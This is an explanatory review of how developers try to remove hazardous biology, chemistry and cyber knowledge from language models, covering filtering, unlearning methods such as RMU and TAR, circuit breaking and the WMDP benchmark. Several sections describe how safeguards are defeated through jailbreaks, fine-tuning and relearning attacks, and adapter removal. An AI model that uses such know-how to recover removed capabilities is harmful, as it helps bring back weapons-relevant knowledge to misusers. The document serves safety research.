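# At which stage to remove a dangerous capability from an AI model

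## The stages at which a capability can be removed, and how removal is tested

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. It learns to do this from an enormous collection of writing, some of which covers how pathogens spread, how toxic chemicals behave and how intruders get into computer systems. Much of this knowledge is dual-use, meaning it can be used for both good and harm. The virology that helps a vaccine researcher could also help someone planning an attack. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, several developers added safeguards to their new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

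A developer can add a safeguard against a dangerous capability at almost any stage, from choosing the model's training data to deciding who may use the model. The stage affects how easily someone can undo the safeguard, how much of the capability then returns, how much harmless ability the model loses, and whether any protection remains once outsiders have their own copy of the model.

### From corpus to release

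Development starts with a corpus, a body of text mostly from the web. Developers usually measure its size in tokens, the short words and word fragments into which software splits the text. For their biology experiments in *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used about 410 million English-language web documents, or 500 billion tokens, far less than popular models of similar size were trained on. At this stage the developer can apply data filtering, which uses keyword lists or classifiers to find documents on a chosen subject and removes them before training begins. The model never trains on them, so filtering changes what it learns. There are too many documents to check by hand, so filtering misses some relevant text and removes some harmless text.

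Next comes pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The model consists of millions or billions of adjustable numbers, its weights, and during pretraining it guesses each token of the corpus from the tokens before it. The loss measures how bad the guesses are. For a text of $N$ tokens it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a loss of about 0.69; at one in a hundred the loss is about 4.6. After each batch of text, an algorithm shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. One such shift is a step, and a fine-tuning step is the same thing in later training. Pretraining took O'Brien and colleagues 119,209 steps of about 4.2 million tokens each. Fine-tuning steps are usually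 far smaller, which makes a bare count of steps a poor measure of effort.

A developer can also intervene during pretraining with a technique such as gradient routing, which steers what the model learns about a chosen subject into one part of the network. Deleting that part afterwards should remove the knowledge, and the developer can keep a complete copy of the model for users who need it.

Many developers end pretraining with a shorter phase on selected text, which they call annealing or midtraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, this phase used 50 billion tokens. Half came from web pages not used earlier in pretraining, about 30% from academic papers and encyclopedia articles, and the remaining fifth from instruction-following text. Developers can filter this data too, and filtering arguably matters more per document in this phase because it has the highest concentration of specialist literature.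 A developer who carefully filtered only the web pages could still train the model on the same knowledge from journal articles.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but makes a poor assistant. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a much smaller set of examples, turns it into a usable one. At this stage developers do refusal training, using examples that pair harmful requests with polite refusals. This changes how the model responds but leaves its knowledge in place. Unlearning also works on the trained model, but it aims to adjust the weights so that the model no longer shows certain knowledge at all. The main dispute about unlearning is whether it removes the knowledge or only hides it.

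If the developer keeps the finished model on its own machines, people use it through a website or an API, a programming interface that passes requests from customers' software to the model. The developer can then run an inference filter, a classifier that screens inputs, outputs or the network's internal activity. It can also impose access control, which limits the model or some of its capabilities to certain users, usually after checking who they are. Neither measure removes the capability from the model. If the developer publishes the weights instead, anyone can download, run and retrain the model, nobody can recall it, and the only safeguards that come with it are those built into the weights.

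Developers rarely rely on a single stage. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a strategy of layering safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring, so that the failure of one does less damage. Researchers still have to test each layer by itself to find out what it contributes, and the test requires a definition of success.

### Suppression and removal

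Researchers begin by dividing what a model can do into a forget domain, the subject they want it to be bad at, and a retain domain, everything it should stay good at. The boundary between the two is always partly arbitrary. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) chose medicine as the forget domain and put biology in the retain domain. They picked a harmless subject to forget because the models they had the resources to train were too small to show dangerous capabilities. They included biology because, of the subjects close to medicine, it is the most likely to be damaged by accident. O'Brien and colleagues instead divided biology itself. Their forget domain is a harmless stand-in for knowledge about biological threats, and their retain domain includes high-school and college biology. They left virology out of their retain tests because it overlaps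 too much with the forget domain.

The developer wants a high loss, or a low test score, on the forget domain and no change on the retain domain. Loss is convenient because it is informative even for small models that fail every exam. Rathi and Radford caution that measuring loss favours one version of their method, which intervenes directly on the loss for forget-domain tokens during training, so they also had their largest models answer exam questions and write free responses.

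A model may do poorly on the forget domain because the developer has removed the knowledge from its weights, or because the developer has only suppressed knowledge that is still there. An ordinary quiz cannot distinguish removal from suppression. In a 2023 study quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, Jain and colleagues argued that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities. It typically adds a thin "wrapper" that gives the illusion of change, and a little more fine-tuning on a related task revives the old capability.

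That argument suggests testing removal by training the model further and measuring how fast its forget-domain score climbs back towards that of a comparable model that never had the safeguard. Knowledge that was only hidden should return after little training, whereas a model that never had it must learn it from scratch, which takes more text and computing. The return of the capability is called recovery, and further training meant to cause it is called adversarial fine-tuning. Tamper resistance is the amount of further training that a safeguard withstands, measured in steps, tokens or money.

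The test has a flaw, because a model trained on enough virology will learn virology whether or not it knew any before. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) addresses this with a protocol from Deeb and Roger (2024), in which the retraining text concerns the erased concept but leaves out direct answers to the test questions. If the model can answer them afterwards, the information was probably still in the weights. For two unlearning methods, accuracy averaged over 18 concepts had finished recovering by the second pass through the text. Some doubt remains, because a model can often work out a missing fact from related facts it still has, as *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) points out, drawing on earlier benchmark studies.

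*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes cases in which fine-tuning on harmless text brought back forgotten content, even though the text did not overlap with the removed material. Organisations routinely fine-tune models on their own documents and could remove a safeguard this way without intending to, so O'Brien and colleagues test safeguards against ordinary fine-tuning on encyclopedia text as well as against adversarial fine-tuning.

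*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) objects to testing removal by retraining, because retraining changes the weights and so in effect produces a new model. The paper proposes a stricter test in which only the prompt may change, and its method still recovers some supposedly unlearned knowledge. Such a recovery is strong evidence that the knowledge was never removed, since the weights are unchanged. A failure to recover it is weaker evidence of removal, because a better prompt might have worked. The objection to retraining matters little in practice when the concern is misuse, since an attacker who can retrain a model will not care whether it still counts as the same model.

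### Who is trying to get the capability back

The weakest attacker can only type prompts and read the replies. This attacker relies on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer what it would normally refuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that jailbreaking has become more difficult, but users still sometimes succeed by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. Refusal training and inference filters are largely meant to stop this kind of attacker. Suppressing the capability may be enough here if it holds against every wording someone tries.

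Some providers also let customers fine-tune a model through the API. The customer supplies the examples, the provider runs the training, and the customer can query the result but never holds the weights. This fine-tuning can remove refusal training, but the provider can still change the model afterwards. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the provider apply unlearning after the customer's fine-tuning, just before putting the model into service. Retraining can undo unlearning, but that hardly matters here because the customer's training comes first. The paper excludes retraining after unlearning from its threat model.

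Once someone holds a model's weights, the developer can no longer counter what they do with it. They can retrain the model for as long as their budget lasts, tamper with the network's internal activity as it runs, and leave out any filter. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) notes that guard models, which screen inputs and outputs, remain useful at deployment, but they cannot prevent changes to the weights. Misuse is also harder to trace because the model runs on machines that no developer monitors. Suppressing a capability therefore gives very little protection in this setting, and the protection from removing it depends on how expensive it is to relearn.

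### The WMDP benchmark

A direct test of whether a model could help build a weapon would need questions that are dangerous to publish. Li and colleagues therefore made a public substitute, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), and released it with RMU, an unlearning method. WMDP has 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each has four options, so random guessing scores 25% on average.

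The questions cost more than $200,000 to develop. Academics and technical consultants first drew up threat models, which describe the stages of an attack, and then wrote questions about knowledge an attacker might need at those stages. They asked about precursors to hazardous knowledge, its components and closely related knowledge, but not the hazardous knowledge itself. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question. The team removed any question that an expert flagged as sensitive, had two more specialists review each biology and chemistry question, and took legal advice on US export controls.

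WMDP is thus a proxy by design, and low scores are easier to interpret than high ones. A model that does badly probably lacks knowledge that an attacker would want, but one that does well may still be unable to combine the facts into a working plan. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) similarly cautions, about its chemistry results, that a gap between two models on a forced-choice quiz does not directly establish a gap in their practical capacity for misuse.

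Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions that their screening had marked as too sensitive to publish, and used them to check whether the public questions were a good substitute. Both before and after unlearning, a model with 7 billion parameters scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones. This result covers only one model and one subject, but it suggests that the public score tracks more sensitive knowledge.

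Current models do well on WMDP. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives biology scores of 78% to 86% for four open-weights models, a range too narrow to rank strong models by danger. The benchmark is more useful for detecting removal, which is measured by how far a model's score drops towards the 25% expected from guessing.

WMDP's biology questions have a known weakness, because a model can score far above the 25% expected from random guessing without knowing the biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the questions right. They also gave three large models the answer options without the questions, and the models still chose correctly 50% to 55% of the time. One of the three had a reported knowledge cutoff before WMDP's release, so prior exposure to the test is an unlikely explanation for its score. A model that scores 40%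 after filtering or unlearning may therefore have kept some of the knowledge, or it may have none and be guessing from patterns in the answer options.

O'Brien and colleagues use two remedies. They drop the 405 questions that all three models could guess from the options alone, which leaves 868. Separately, they score answers without showing the options. In the standard format the model sees four lettered options, and its answer is the letter to which it gives the highest probability. With the options hidden it sees only the question $q$, and the experimenters calculate how probable each candidate answer $a$, with tokens $a_1,\dots,a_n$, would be as a continuation:

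$$\text{score}(a) = \frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(a_i \mid q, a_1,\dots,a_{i-1})$$

The candidate with the highest score counts as the model's choice. Each extra token multiplies in another probability below one, so the score is divided by the length $|a|$ to avoid penalizing answers just for being long. In this format, the model can no longer compare the options and pick the one that looks most like a right answer. Random guessing still scores 25%. Only 1,076 questions suit the format, because the others make no sense without the options, such as those with "both A and C" as an answer.

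The difference is large even for models without the paper's safeguards. These are biology scores in per cent, as O'Brien and colleagues measured them:

| Model | All questions | Guessable questions removed | Options hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own unfiltered model | 52.8 | 43.2 | 36.3 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 67.3 | 58.3 | 42.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4 | 64.6 | 46.3 |

The stricter formats make a safeguard's effect harder to measure. The unfiltered model in the first row scores about 28 points above chance on the full set, 18 without the guessable questions, and 11 with the options hidden. With a smaller margin, a safeguard can lower the score less before it reaches chance, and a few points of noise matter more.

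A low score can also mislead, because filtering might remove exam-style pages along with the biology and leave a model unpractised at multiple-choice questions. To check, O'Brien and colleagues trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on nearly 99,000 more multiple-choice documents, after screening out biology research. Both models gained about two points on the 868 harder questions, so lack of practice explains little of the roughly ten-point gap between them.

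## Unlearning after training: the WMDP benchmark and RMU

Li and colleagues argue for unlearning by pointing to the weaknesses of other safeguards. Jailbreaks can get past refusal training. Data filtering doesn't help developers who start from a finished model, and a customer can later fine-tune the knowledge back in. If unlearning succeeds, even a jailbroken model lacks the dangerous knowledge.

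Unlearning also avoids a second pretraining run, which matters most when a developer discovers a hazard only after pretraining has ended. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, considered it impractical to filter a modern corpus and then pretrain again. Unlearning also needs much less labelling than filtering, which requires a decision about every document. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, suppressed capabilities almost completely using labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data. Kale and Harris (2026), in *ConceptGuard*, add that third parties can introduce hazardous knowledge through fine-tuning, over which the original developer has little control. They still call unlearning only a candidate solution, because current methods may hide the knowledge without removing it.

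### How RMU works

As a language model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token and passes them to the next layer. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) changes these activations instead of training the model to give different answers.

The developer first collects a forget text and a retain text. For the forget text, Li and colleagues used biology papers and passages from public software repositories. They did not train on the WMDP questions, because they wanted the model to lose a whole subject and not just the answers to one test. Their retain text came from encyclopedia articles. They had also gathered harmless biology and computing texts to use as retain text, but the method worked better when the retain text was unlike the forget text, because similar text tended to reteach the model what they were trying to remove.

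The developer then makes two copies of the model, freezes one and trains the other. Let $h_0(x)$ be the frozen copy's activations at a chosen layer when it reads text $x$, and $h(x)$ those of the copy in training. The forget loss is

$$L_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f}\,\lVert h(x_f) - c\,u \rVert^2$$

where $x_f$ is a piece of forget text, $u$ is a direction picked at random before training, and $c$ sets how far along it the activations should go. Lowering this loss pulls the activations towards the same meaningless target whatever the text is about. The later layers then have little to work with. The retain loss is

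$$L_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_r}\,\lVert h(x_r) - h_0(x_r) \rVert^2$$

which grows whenever the activations on retain text $x_r$ drift from those of the frozen copy. Training lowers the sum $L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha L_{\text{retain}}$, where a larger $\alpha$ protects general ability more and forgets less. Li and colleagues updated only the chosen layer and the two before it, which saved enough memory to treat a model with 34 billion parameters.

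In the first version of their paper, Li and colleagues called the method CUT and used a more elaborate target. They compared the frozen model's activations under prompts describing it as a novice in a topic with those under prompts describing it as an expert, and used the difference to push the activations on forget text towards the novice's. RMU replaced this with the random direction. The original scores below are percentages for CUT on an early set of 4,157 WMDP questions. MMLU is a general multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Guessing scores 25% on all three tests.

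| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 65.5 | 42.9 | 58.5 |
| Zephyr-7B after unlearning | 29.3 | 24.9 | 57.0 |
| Yi-34B | 76.3 | 45.8 | 72.9 |
| Yi-34B after unlearning | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.0 |

These were good results for 2024. The best of three earlier methods that Li and colleagues tried on Zephyr-7B left its biology score at 45.2% and lowered its MMLU score more than RMU did. However, RMU's small drop in the MMLU average understates the damage to the subjects closest to the hazard. Zephyr-7B kept its scores in college biology and college computer science but did far worse in virology and computer security, and two subjects out of 57 barely affect the average. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability.

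The researchers also looked for signs that the knowledge was still in the model. A probe, a simple classifier trained to read answers from a model's activations, did only slightly better than chance. An automated search for jailbreaks got the original Yi-34B to answer in fewer than 50 steps, while the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, or more than seven hours on one data-centre processor. The jailbreak test used one question from each subject.

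### Whether the knowledge was gone

A failed probe is weak evidence that RMU removed the information, because RMU scrambles the activations that the probe reads. Deeb and Roger point out that probes get low accuracy on RMU models even though people can jailbreak those models. They therefore looked for the information in the weights.

They begin by defining removal. Suppose a model has learned that the World Health Organization dates from 1948. Had the right answer been 1949, training would have produced slightly different weights. An unlearning method has removed the fact if nothing about the final weights would let anyone work out which year the model had learned. If $Y$ is the answer, $\theta$ the trained weights and $U$ the unlearning procedure, the condition is

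$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

where $I$, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with their retraining test. They choose facts that do not help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and unlearn them all. They then fine-tune the model on four fifths of the facts (628) and test it on the remaining 157. If its accuracy on those 157 recovers, the training has uncovered knowledge that was hidden in the weights. To check that the training could not teach the held-out facts, Deeb and Roger invented names and birth years and ran the same training on a model that had never seen them. That model reached at most 31.2% accuracy on the held-out birth years, not far above chance.

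The main experiments used Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, and three unlearning methods including RMU. The forget sets were dates of twentieth-century events, groups of MMLU subjects, and WMDP questions from which Deeb and Roger had removed overlapping items. They measured success by the recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{held-out accuracy of the unlearned model after fine-tuning}}{\text{held-out accuracy of the original model after the same fine-tuning}}$$

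The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method, as long as unlearning had lowered the model's accuracy on the retain set by no more than 5%. Guessing alone gets a quarter of the questions right, so if the original model scored 65%, pure guessing would count as a recovery of 38%. Even so, 88% means that most of the knowledge had survived. Applying RMU more strongly did not help much. Fine-tuning still recovered the dates at a strength that reduced the model to guessing on the retain set. Deeb and Roger also tested the RMU model that Li and colleagues had released, and recovered most of its lost accuracy.

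The invented birthdays were an exception. A model can know these only if it is fine-tuned on them, so Deeb and Roger did that before applying unlearning. Two of the three methods then had recovery rates below 35%, while RMU's remained high. Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge added by fine-tuning is stored more shallowly and is easier to remove. Many unlearning benchmarks add their facts this way before removing them, so their results probably overstate how well the methods work on dangerous knowledge, which mostly comes from pretraining.

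The test can show that information remains in a model, but not that it has been removed. A method that hid each fact in a different part of the network might pass, because uncovering some facts would not expose the others. The test also requires independent facts, so it does not work for skills such as programming. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that Łucki and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by other means, finding that existing unlearning methods mostly obscure knowledge and are not meaningfully more robust than ordinary safety fine-tuning.

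Some unlearned knowledge returns in ordinary conversation, without any retraining. Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, told models that their answer to a WMDP biology question was wrong and had them choose again from the other three options, where guessing would succeed a third of the time. Versions of Llama 3 8B treated with two methods that directly penalize unwanted answers had initially scored about 25%, no better than guessing among four options, but they got roughly 60% to 68% of these second attempts right. The RMU version got 37% right, close to guessing. RMU seems to hold up much better in this test, but the model had also become unresponsive. When it was told that it was wrong and could choose from all four options again, it changed its answer only 18% of the time, whereas the original model almost always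 did. Pan and Wang interpret this as rigidity rather than erasure of the knowledge.

### Distilling an unlearned model into a new one

Lee and colleagues asked whether training a model to behave differently could ever remove what it knows. They trained a small model, with 100 million parameters, on equal amounts of English and Korean, treating Korean as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous capability. They then trained a second model only on English, and trained the bilingual model to copy its outputs until the two were almost indistinguishable, which is the best behaviour unlearning can produce.

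Training the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs was not enough to remove its knowledge of Korean. When Lee and colleagues then trained both models on Korean for up to 500 steps, the bilingual model relearned the language much faster than the English-only model learned it. But a new network with random weights, trained to copy the same English-only outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. Since the new network and the bilingual model had copied the same outputs, the difference had to come from the bilingual model's old weights. A second experiment, with multiplication and division as the forget domain and addition and subtraction as the retain domain, gave the same result.

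A possible remedy is distillation, which means training one model, the student, to reproduce another's output probabilities. Lee and colleagues unlearned a capability in the usual way and then distilled the result into a student with random weights. The student learned to behave like the unlearned model without inheriting the capability still hidden in it. This slowed relearning for all three unlearning methods they tried, including RMU, and in some cases made it almost as slow as in a model trained on filtered data. RMU did less well in arithmetic, where it had damaged the skills meant to be kept, addition and subtraction, before distillation began. Accuracy on these was 62%, compared with 80% under the best method.

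Training a student from nothing is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried a cheaper version called UNDO, which starts from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its scale, and $\alpha$ (unrelated to the $\alpha$ in RMU) sets how much of the old network to overwrite. Distillation then repairs the damage. More damage made the removal last longer but took more computing to repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60% to 80% of the computing.

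The extra compute removes much of the original appeal of unlearning, which was to avoid another pretraining run, though the method still reduces the amount of labelling needed. Many developers distil large models into smaller ones anyway to make them cheaper to run, and for them the unlearning step adds little compute.

The evidence also comes from small models, the largest of which was Gemma 2 2B, with 2 billion parameters. Lee and colleagues used it for their WMDP experiments. In all of these experiments, UNDO slowed relearning across seven kinds of retraining attack, but the model's MMLU score fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar balance of robustness and general ability. Lee and colleagues think they trained too little, since they distilled on only 0.015% as much text as the model's original corpus. A large developer could distill on more text, but these experiments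 do not show how much a frontier model would need.

### Newer methods and relearning

Later researchers have tried to get the same durability without rebuilding the network. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) argues that earlier methods fail because they disrupt general representations that harmful and harmless abilities share, which fine-tuning quickly repairs. CIR changes only representations specific to the unwanted facts. On WMDP, the paper reports more than 30 times the robustness of earlier methods and 30 times less disruption. It also notes that making a model safe in biology or cybersecurity would require unlearning orders of magnitude more facts, and that the texts available for unlearning are mostly harmless.

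*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) applies Deeb and Roger's test to CIR and to an extension of it that also acts on minor components of the representations. With RMU and CIR combined, accuracy on the cybersecurity questions was 28.0% after unlearning and 50.5% after fine-tuning on the other facts, so much of the knowledge was still in the model. The extension, paired with a different unlearning method, did far better on biology, where accuracy rose only from 22.8% to 26.4%, still about chance. The MMLU scores were 64.1% and 64.5%. The two methods can't be compared directly because the subjects differ, but the biology result is strong evidence of removal on a test that RMU failed. The fine-tuning covered 80% of a modest set of facts. An attacker with a large biology corpus could train for much longer and could also teach the model the missing facts, which the test deliberately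 rules out.

Other gains are more modest. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) adds a component to RMU and tests it on Llama 3.2 3B. The addition reduced, but did not eliminate, the return of forgotten knowledge after retraining on the forgotten material and after fine-tuning on unrelated instructions. It also slightly reduced retained knowledge and general ability.

A claim of resistance can also mean very little when the method removed almost nothing. In *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, Ronchetti (2026) fine-tuned unlearned versions of the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B on hazard-related text for 100 steps. A model unlearned with an ordinary version of the method regained half of what it had lost within 30 steps, while Ronchetti's versions regained nothing. But the original model scored 49.4% on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, and the better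 of Ronchetti's versions still scored 48.2% before the fine-tuning, a difference of about 24 questions out of 1,987. The method did make the model much less willing to answer harmful requests, and Ronchetti accepts that it mainly steers the model towards refusal and leaves the facts in place.

How a developer stores the change also affects how easily others can undo it. In *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) store the change in adapters, small modules inserted between the existing parts of a network, and leave the network's own weights unchanged. Removing the adapters restores the original computation. This is convenient for a company that runs the model itself and wants to keep both versions, but it offers no protection once the weights are public, because anyone who downloads the model can remove the adapters without retraining.

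### Damage to neighbouring science

The loss of virology knowledge that Li and colleagues saw in 2024 has proved hard to avoid. Ronchetti explains that someone patching a security flaw and someone exploiting it use the same technical terms, as do a vaccine researcher and a person trying to make a virus spread more easily. The model's early and middle layers represent both kinds of text similarly, and only later layers clearly distinguish their purposes. A change aimed at one therefore tends to affect the other. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) makes the related criticism that RMU and similar methods disturb activations without regard to the features those activations carry.

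Standard tests can miss this damage because they measure forgetting on one subject and general ability on others. Kale and Harris built ConceptGuard to measure both on the same subject. It has 2,583 pairs of requests covering 68 dual-use concepts, and each pair has a harmful and a harmless request about the same concept. They fine-tuned four models on answers to both kinds of request, then applied four unlearning methods, including RMU, to the harmful half. They measured how much each model's answers still overlapped with the reference answers, on a scale from 0 to 1.

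The simplest method trains the model away from the harmful answers and towards the harmless ones. On a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, it cut the overlap on harmful requests from 0.68 to 0.12, but it also cut the overlap on harmless requests from 0.70 to 0.09, which was below the 0.18 measured before any of this training. A version ten times larger showed the same pattern, with its score on harmless requests falling from 0.68 to 0.12, below its starting point of 0.39. None of the four methods separated harmful from harmless uses as well as training a model only on the harmless half did. Kale and Harris added the knowledge by fine-tuning, which Deeb and Roger found easier to reverse, so separating the two uses may be even harder for knowledge from pretraining.

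Ronchetti's method tries to protect harmless uses directly. It records the model's activations on harmless requests from ConceptGuard, finds the directions in which they vary most, and blocks any weight change that would act along those directions. Models accepted at least 99.6% of harmless requests in the main experiments, but this measure counts whether a model complies, not whether its answer is right. On Granite-4.2-3B, one version of the method lowered the cybersecurity score from 38.4% to 28.1%, but it also lowered the MMLU score from 52.4% to 32.3%. The model still accepted 99.8% of harmless requests. Across the four models tested, every large drop in hazardous knowledge came with a drop in general knowledge.

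*SAUL* (Choi, Yang and Park, 2026) limits the damage by having the developer set a minimum loss on the forget text that counts as enough forgetting. Once the model's loss stays above that minimum, training works only on preserving everything else. On WMDP and two other benchmarks, this gave a better balance between forgetting and general ability than comparable methods. The threshold is hard to choose because a high loss on the forget text shows only that the model no longer predicts that text well. Choi and colleagues also designed the method to withstand small changes to the weights, but they caution that this alone does not mean the model will resist attempts to recover the knowledge.

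## Fine-tuning meant to survive tampering: refusal training, TAR and circuit breaking

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes refusal training as the main way the industry reduces misuse. Developers usually either fine-tune the model on example refusals, or have people compare pairs of answers and then train the model to write the kind those people prefer. Neither method trains the model to lose the knowledge of chemistry or virology it would need to answer a harmful request.

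Refusal training takes little extra work because developers already fine-tune their models and can add refusals to the training examples. It also lets a vaccine researcher keep using the model for virology, except when the model wrongly refuses a harmless question.

Refusal training is also very easy to undo. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which fine-tuning on as few as ten examples jailbroke GPT-3.5, a closed model. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning on harmless data also made models more willing to answer harmful requests, with very little loss of general ability.

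The "wrapper" account of Jain and colleagues explains why so little training is enough. If refusal training has only added a thin layer that diverts certain requests, an attacker only has to disable that layer, without teaching the model any chemistry. Ordinary fine-tuning could disable it by accident, since training on harmless documents doesn't reward the model for keeping its refusals.

A more durable safeguard would have to make the safety behavior added by fine-tuning much harder to remove, or change the model's underlying capabilities. Researchers have tried to do this by training against simulated attackers (TAR) and by redirecting the model's internal activity (circuit breaking).

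### TAR: training against a simulated attacker

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method called Tampering Attack Resistance, or TAR. The developer first adds an ordinary safeguard. For dangerous knowledge this is an unlearning method similar to RMU, and for harmful requests it is refusal training. The developer then repeatedly simulates attacks. In each round, they fine-tune a copy of the model for 64 steps to break the safeguard, measure how well the safeguard survived, and adjust the original model so that the next attack is less effective.

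If $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $A(\theta)$ for the weights after a simulated attack $A$, training minimises

$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{A}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(A(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

The first term is low when the safeguard still works after the attack. The second is low when the model, before any attack, still predicts harmless text well and processes it much as it did at the start. The two $\lambda$s balance durability against general ability.

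Calculating exactly how each original weight affects the result of a 64-step attack would take a great deal of computation, so TAR approximates the effect by treating the attack as a fixed shift in the weights. The developer works out which changes would improve the attacked copy and applies the same changes to the original.

The choice of $L_{\text{TR}}$ mattered a lot. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained the model to make the attacker's own loss as high as possible, the loss rose sharply for the first few steps of the attack, but then it fell again and the attack succeeded. They got better results by rewarding the attacked copy for high entropy on the forget text, meaning that its predictions are spread over many possible next tokens. With this objective, the simulated attacks eventually failed at every step.

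Tamirisa and colleagues assumed an attacker who fine-tunes for about 500 steps. They excluded jailbreaks, as well as attackers who could afford a large share of the cost of pretraining, because such attackers could train their own model without safeguards. The table shows their results, in per cent, for Llama 3 8B Instruct on WMDP, the harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. The "after" columns show averages over 26 fine-tuning attacks for biology and 24 for each of the other subjects.

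| WMDP subject | Unprotected model | RMU before | RMU after | TAR before | TAR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 31.2 | 64.9 | 28.1 | 35.2 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 27.5 | 46.0 | 28.4 | 27.1 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 29.5 | 42.2 | 23.6 | 28.6 |

Fine-tuning brought the RMU models' scores most of the way back to those of the unprotected models, while the TAR models stayed fairly close to the 25% expected from guessing. However, TAR also lowered scores on the MMLU subjects that the model was supposed to keep by an average of 10.6 points.

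TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. On average across five fine-tuning attacks, jailbreak prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time against the attacked TAR model and 72.5% against the attacked ordinary refusal-trained model. The TAR model also scored 6.3 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, compared with 8.1 for the ordinary model.

Qi and colleagues report that the TAR paper originally claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 fine-tuning steps. The later version claims hundreds. Even 5,000 steps would have cost an attacker little. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning in the experiments of O'Brien and colleagues cost about $200. The model was small, however, and the post's author knew of no rigorous study of how the resistance of different safeguards changes with model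 size.

### Circuit breaking: redirecting internal activity

Circuit breaking, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, works on the activations inside the network, as RMU does. Its technical name is representation rerouting. Unlike RMU, it has no fixed target. It trains the model until its activations on harmful text point in a direction unrelated to the one they had before. If $h_0(x)$ are the original activations on a harmful text $x$ and $h(x)$ the new ones, training pushes

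$$\cos\big(h(x), h_0(x)\big) = \frac{h(x)\cdot h_0(x)}{\lVert h(x)\rVert\,\lVert h_0(x)\rVert}$$

towards zero. The later layers then no longer receive the activity from which they used to build a harmful answer.

Circuit breaking is well suited to defending against jailbreaks because it acts on the model's representation of harmful content. A jailbreak changes the wording of a request, but the model presumably still has to represent the harmful content somewhere to give a harmful answer. Che and colleagues describe circuit breaking as one of the two best available methods for making open-weight models resist jailbreaks.

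Fine-tuning, however, can reverse this redirection of activity. When Tamirisa and colleagues put a circuit-breaking version of Llama 3 8B Instruct through the same five fine-tuning attacks, jailbreak prompts succeeded 84.8% of the time, worse than the 72.5% for plain refusal training. Circuit breaking did keep nearly all of the model's conversational ability, with a score of 8.0. O'Brien and colleagues later compared circuit breaking with data filtering and also tested the two together.

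### What independent tests found

Qi and colleagues retested TAR using the model and code its developers had released. They repeated three of the original fine-tuning attacks five times each, changing only the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of a training run. In the original tests, two of these attacks had failed completely and the third had raised the WMDP biology score to about 45%. Those results all fell within the range Qi and colleagues saw, but each attack's best run raised the score above 60%, close to the model's score before TAR. An attacker would have needed only a few runs of 1,000 steps each.

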